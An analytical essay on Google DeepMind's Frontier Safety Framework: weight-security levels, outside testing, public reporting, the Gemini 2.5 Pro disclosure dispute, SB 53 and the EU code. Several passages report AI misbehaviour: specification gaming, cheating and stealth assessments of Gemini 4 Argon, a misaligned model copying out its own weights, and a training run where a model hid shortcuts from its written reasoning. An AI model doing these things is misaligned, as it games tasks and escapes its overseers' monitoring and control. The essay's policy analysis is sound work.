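### Gemini 4 Argon

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the day Google announced wider access to Argon, introduced the company's approach to the model's safety and security. In the loss of control chapter of the model's safety report, Google DeepMind assessed Argon against the CCLs and the TCL. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, which implies that Argon was below both machine learning R&D CCLs, since the higher one requires full automation of a research team's work.

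In the same chapter, DeepMind assessed Argon for specification gaming (following a task's literal instructions while missing its purpose), cheating and overreach. This assessment gives evidence about what Argon is inclined to do, so it cannot settle whether Argon reached the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, which concerns what a model is able to do. A good result would help DeepMind argue that the risk was acceptable even if Argon had reached the TCL.

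### Protecting the weights

Version 1.0 had its own ranked security levels. Google DeepMind compared them with a scale from RAND, an American research institute, on which each higher level is meant to stop more capable attackers.

| Level in version 1.0 | Main protection | Approximate RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Standard industry controls, such as multi-factor authentication | None given |
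| 1: Controlled access | Locked-down storage, with development models kept apart from production models | 3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the raw weights alone, with exceptions for business need | 3 to 4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Access only through hardened workstations with extra logging | 4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | Humans generally cannot reach the weights, even when acting together | 5 |

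Stein-Perlman was disappointed that DeepMind's "status quo" was level 0, and that the levels were mostly about developers' access. Shah replied that DeepMind had concentrated on what it would take to increase its protection, and had left out many of RAND's example measures because Google already applied them. He named an insider threat programme and advanced red-teaming, both from RAND level 3, but added that he did not personally know the details. If he was right, "level 0" understated Google's security, but readers of version 1.0 could not have known this.

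Stein-Perlman also objected that some people could access the weights on their own at every level except the top one. Almost a year earlier, Anthropic had said it was implementing two-party control, which prevents any one person from accessing the weights alone, though he noted that it had not announced success. Shah doubted that Anthropic had meant to claim so much. He argued that a company that rents computers from a cloud provider is trusting the provider not to look at the model, and that the cryptographic methods that could prevent this are very expensive. Stein-Perlman thanked him and said he was pretty ignorant on the topic.

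Shah's argument fairly corrects the claim about Anthropic but does little to defend version 1.0. Google has its own data centres, and two-party control would still make it harder for one dishonest or hacked employee to take the weights. DeepMind later moved in this direction. The measures that versions 3.0 and 3.1 suggest for security level 3 include some "designed to prevent unilateral access".

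From version 2.0 onwards, DeepMind dropped its own ladder, used RAND's levels and recommended one for each CCL:

| CCL | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyber autonomy | 2 | CCL removed | CCL removed |
| Harmful manipulation | No CCL | 2 | 2+ |
| Machine learning R&D, acceleration ("uplift" in 2.0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
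| Machine learning R&D, automation ("autonomy" in 2.0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

This finally tied security to particular capabilities, but the levels for misuse are fairly low. DeepMind had equated even version 1.0's first step above the status quo with RAND level 3. The comparison is rough, because version 1.0 referred to an interim RAND paper and the later versions to the final report.

DeepMind's reasons differ by domain. For CBRN, it argues that the people a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. But they might not need to, because a more capable group could steal the weights and leak them, and DeepMind itself writes that a leak could be highly damaging. In cybersecurity, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but it expects automated defence to limit the harm and thinks stronger security would hinder innovation too much. It recommends more protection for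 models that speed up AI research, because a thief could use one to develop other dangerous capabilities.

Security level 2+, new in version 3.1, adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* treats it as one of the update's main improvements. The recommended security is higher, but meeting it may not have required much new work at Google. The examples include dedicated insider risk teams and advanced red-teaming, which closely resemble the two measures that Shah said Google already had in 2024.

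All of these levels are recommendations to the whole industry and do not commit Google to a particular level of security for its own models. Google DeepMind describes them as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", and adds that its own security may commonly exceed them. Suppose a Google model reaches the acceleration CCL, where the recommended level is 3, and a rival protects a similar model only at level 2. Under version 3.1, Google could also use level 2, judge that adequate and continue developing the model.

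DeepMind argues that its recommendations will be effective only if the entire field follows them. This is reasonable for theft, because attackers can target whichever company has the weakest protection. It is much less convincing for a misaligned model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company, a risk that DeepMind also expects security to reduce. Whether a Google model can do that depends mainly on Google's security.

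## Outside checks and public reporting

Google makes nearly all the important decisions under the framework. It sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can check Google's work only if Google lets them test the models or publishes enough for them to follow its reasoning.

Stein-Perlman found no promise of outside checks or public reporting in version 1.0. In *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, he noted that DeepMind was only "exploring" external evaluation. On disclosure, DeepMind said only that it was "exploring internal policies around alerting relevant stakeholder bodies". He complained that the full sentence, which goes on to mention mitigation plans, did not parse. The sentence also doesn't specify the bodies, so they could have been committees inside Google.

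Version 1.0 had no procedure for amendments either. DeepMind expected the framework to change a lot and said it would publish substantive revisions "as appropriate". The missing procedure did not surprise Stein-Perlman, since the document made no formal commitments. A procedure matters more once a framework contains real rules, because a rule constrains a company little if the company can rewrite it just before a launch.

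### What the later versions promise

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Bodies "such as" three named councils | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Who is told | Governments, if Google sees an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 |
| Outside testers | Google "may use" them | "As appropriate" | "As appropriate" |
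| Revision | Periodic review | "Updated at least once a year" | "Reviewed at least once a year" |

The framework has become less specific about who can approve response plans. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) named three bodies that could do so: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how Google was implementing the framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) removed the names.

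Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) adds a one-paragraph section on governance. Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate problems. It does not say which body can stop a release, or whether anyone from outside the company sits on it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which otherwise describes the update as an improvement, calls this section "thin". Journalists and regulators can ask a named council whether it met and what it decided, although a named internal council is still not an independent check.

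Google aims to inform governments when it judges that a model at a CCL poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This disclosure rule would mainly apply to models still inside the company and to released models whose safeguards turn out to be inadequate. It would not normally apply to a model Google has just approved for release, because under version 3.1 Google may not release a model at a misuse CCL until it has accepted the remaining risk.

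Governments would want to hear about those cases, but they might also want to know about a model at a CCL whose safeguards Google considers adequate, in case they disagree. The rule does not cover such models, and it does not commit Google to telling the public anything.

The clauses on outside testers leave the choice to Google throughout. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it might use external evaluators if it needed their expertise to tell how close a model was to a CCL, which treats them as help with Google's own assessment rather than a check on it. The list of what such a framework should contain has changed slightly since then. Version 2.0 included involving external parties "where appropriate", and versions 3.0 and 3.1 have "where required or appropriate". The framework itself never requires it, so "required" presumably refers to the law.

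The change from "updated" to "reviewed" weakens the wording, though it may be more sensible, since a company shouldn't have to alter a good policy every year. The annual review includes an assessment of whether Google has followed its framework. That assessment would probably be the most useful document for an outsider to read, but Google promises only that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review it.

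Version 3.1 also ends with a list of changes, which version 3.0 lacked. The list covers the large additions, such as the TCLs and the glossary, but leaves out this change of verb. Readers still have to compare the texts themselves to find small edits like this.

### The Seoul commitments

Google made firmer promises outside the framework. On 21 May 2024, four days after publishing version 1.0, Google and fifteen other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris in February 2025, six days after Google published version 2.0. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy" a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This is close to the kind of commitment Stein-Perlman had looked for in version 1.0.

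In Fortune's (2025) summary of the part about transparency, Google committed to disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to being open about its risk assessments and their outcomes. The companies could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsiders had taken part.

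The commitments were voluntary. They set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, and no one had the power to enforce them.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The missing deadline became a problem within a year. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, while advertising that it beat competitors on industry benchmarks. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still had not published a model card.

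Google DeepMind's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". In the card, the company said that it publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, and that it would publish the next one when the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised regular reports on dangerous capability tests, "including one coming soon". The introduction to the updated card of 9 May no longer included that promise. The technical report appeared in late June, about three months after the public started using the model.

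On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they objected to the delay, to the lack of detail about external evaluations, and to Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. They asked Google to:

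- define deployment as the point when the public can use a model;
- publish safety evaluation reports on a set timetable for every future release;
- name the government agencies and other third parties that tested each model, and say when they did so.

Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It also answered one of the lawmakers' questions, five months after the release, by saying that the UK institute and other third parties had tested its models and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

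PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* presents the case as a clear breach. That is hard to establish from the Seoul text, because a company that reports late has still reported. But the complaint seems right about the purpose of the commitment. A safety report can help outsiders judge whether a company should release a model, and this one arrived after the public had been using the model for months. Google's policy tied its report to general availability, so the company could release a model to the public as a "preview" and postpone the detailed report.

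Version 2.0 used the same cutoff for safety cases. Google changed the cutoff in version 3.0, published 24 days after the letter. There is no evidence that the letter prompted the change, and the rule covers internal approval, so it would not have made Google publish anything sooner.

Google was not unusual in this period. Nolan noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief, and that OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model.

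### What Google has published since

Google's full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better than the first model card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, to compare Google's report with OpenAI's on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude 4. The paper covered these three because they were among the most detailed that spring, and it found that each included useful details the other two lacked.

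The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited Google with a high level of detail in evaluating AI research capabilities and with comparing its model to both humans and other AI models. Google used RE-Bench, an open-source set of research engineering tasks that other people could also run. The indicator lists no outside evaluation for Google in this area, but it lists one by METR for OpenAI.

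In 2025, Stein-Perlman reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and concluded that they mostly did not support the companies' claims of safety. His main complaint was that the companies seldom explained why the results meant a model was not dangerous, even though the models often appeared to perform well on the tests. Without that explanation, more detail does not necessarily make a report convincing. This is related to his objection to version 1.0, because readers cannot tell much from a score if the company has not said in advance which result would worry it.

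In November 2025 Google published a separate report on how it had applied the framework to Gemini 3 Pro. Zvi Mowshowitz could not understand why the report did not name the outside institutions that tested the model. He hoped they were reputable and perhaps included government institutes, but could not verify this. He suggested that known testers should confirm the basic facts on the day of release, even if their full reports took longer.

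Google (2026) did name some of its testers elsewhere, in its responsibility report, which listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as independent assessors of Gemini 3. The names help, but readers also need to know which tester found what. Specialists in cyberattacks and specialists in deceptive AI look for different things, so if a report says only that outsiders tested the model, readers can't tell whether people with the right expertise examined each risk.

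Naming testers would not make them fully independent, because they depend on the company for access. In 2024, one commenter thanked Stein-Perlman for publicly criticising companies' safety plans, and thought there was probably too little such criticism because people have strong incentives to stay on good terms with AI companies. A testing firm that hopes to be invited back has the same incentive.

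Google's reporting on Gemini 4 Argon was faster and far longer, with a Google DeepMind safety report of more than 90 pages. The report has a general section on independent external safety testing and separate sections on external testing for CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. It has no separate section on external testing for the machine learning R&D and stealth thresholds. Outside testing would be especially valuable there, since the evidence includes Google's own research progress, which outsiders cannot easily observe.

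Google DeepMind's online list, *Model cards*, dates Argon's card to 13 October 2026, the day Google announced wider access. The list gives only one date per model, for either publication or the latest update, so if Google has since revised a card, readers can't tell from the list whether it was available on the day of release.

Google has also disclosed things that the framework did not require it to disclose. It reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity, the kind of announcement that Stein-Perlman had found lacking in version 1.0. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is useful evidence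 for every company that relies on reading a model's reasoning, but it is unflattering to Google, which could have kept it private under version 3.1.

### California's SB 53

Some reporting is now mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Google easily exceeds the revenue threshold and has almost certainly exceeded the computing threshold.

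Such a developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also describe internal governance, which may be why Google added a paragraph on this in version 3.1. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new text and a justification. These rules supply part of the amendment procedure that version 1.0 lacked, although the company can still change the framework before explaining why.

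The Act would also have settled much of the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. Deployment means making the model available to third parties, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so calling a public release a preview would not postpone the duty. The developer must also state how much outside evaluators took part, but it need not use any or name those it uses.

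The company must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This requirement goes further than Google's own disclosure rule, which applies only if Google finds an unmitigated risk.

California's attorney general enforces these duties and can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is very little money for Google, so the deterrent is mostly the publicity and having to defend its conduct in court. The Act also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which could matter more than the fine because outsiders would otherwise struggle to learn that a company had skipped an internal review.

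### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary. Google signed it and Meta refused, but the Act applies to both companies.

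The code's safety and security chapter requires a signatory to give its framework and a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. The signatory must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. This rule is much firmer than the "may" in Google's framework.

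The public receives less information under the code than the AI Office does. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Act gave the Commission the power, from 2 August 2026, to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of Google's size, the maximum would be billions of dollars.

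Google seems to have had the code in mind when it revised its framework. In version 3.0, it added an annual assessment of whether the framework is adequate and whether Google is following it, in wording very close to the code's. It also described the purpose as managing "systemic risk", the EU's term, but changed this to "significant and severe risk" in version 3.1. Version 3.1 also cites Anthropic's SB 53 framework among the documents that informed it, but Google does not say there that its own framework is its compliance document under either regime.

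If Google relies on version 3.1 to comply with SB 53, the Act makes some of the framework's statements legally binding. For example, if Google released a model at the cyber CCL before its reviewers had accepted the remaining risk, the attorney general could now sue, whereas in 2024 critics could only have complained. But Google could use no outside testers without breaking its framework, because it never promised to use them. SB 53 requires companies to follow what they write but sets few requirements for how demanding it must be, which gives them a reason to write that they "may" do something instead of committing to it.

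The EU code does more to check the content, because a regulator can read the full model report and question its reasoning. This is closer to the accountability Stein-Perlman asked for than anything in Google's framework. But the AI Office needs the staff and the will to do this, and the public will mostly be unable to see whether it does so.
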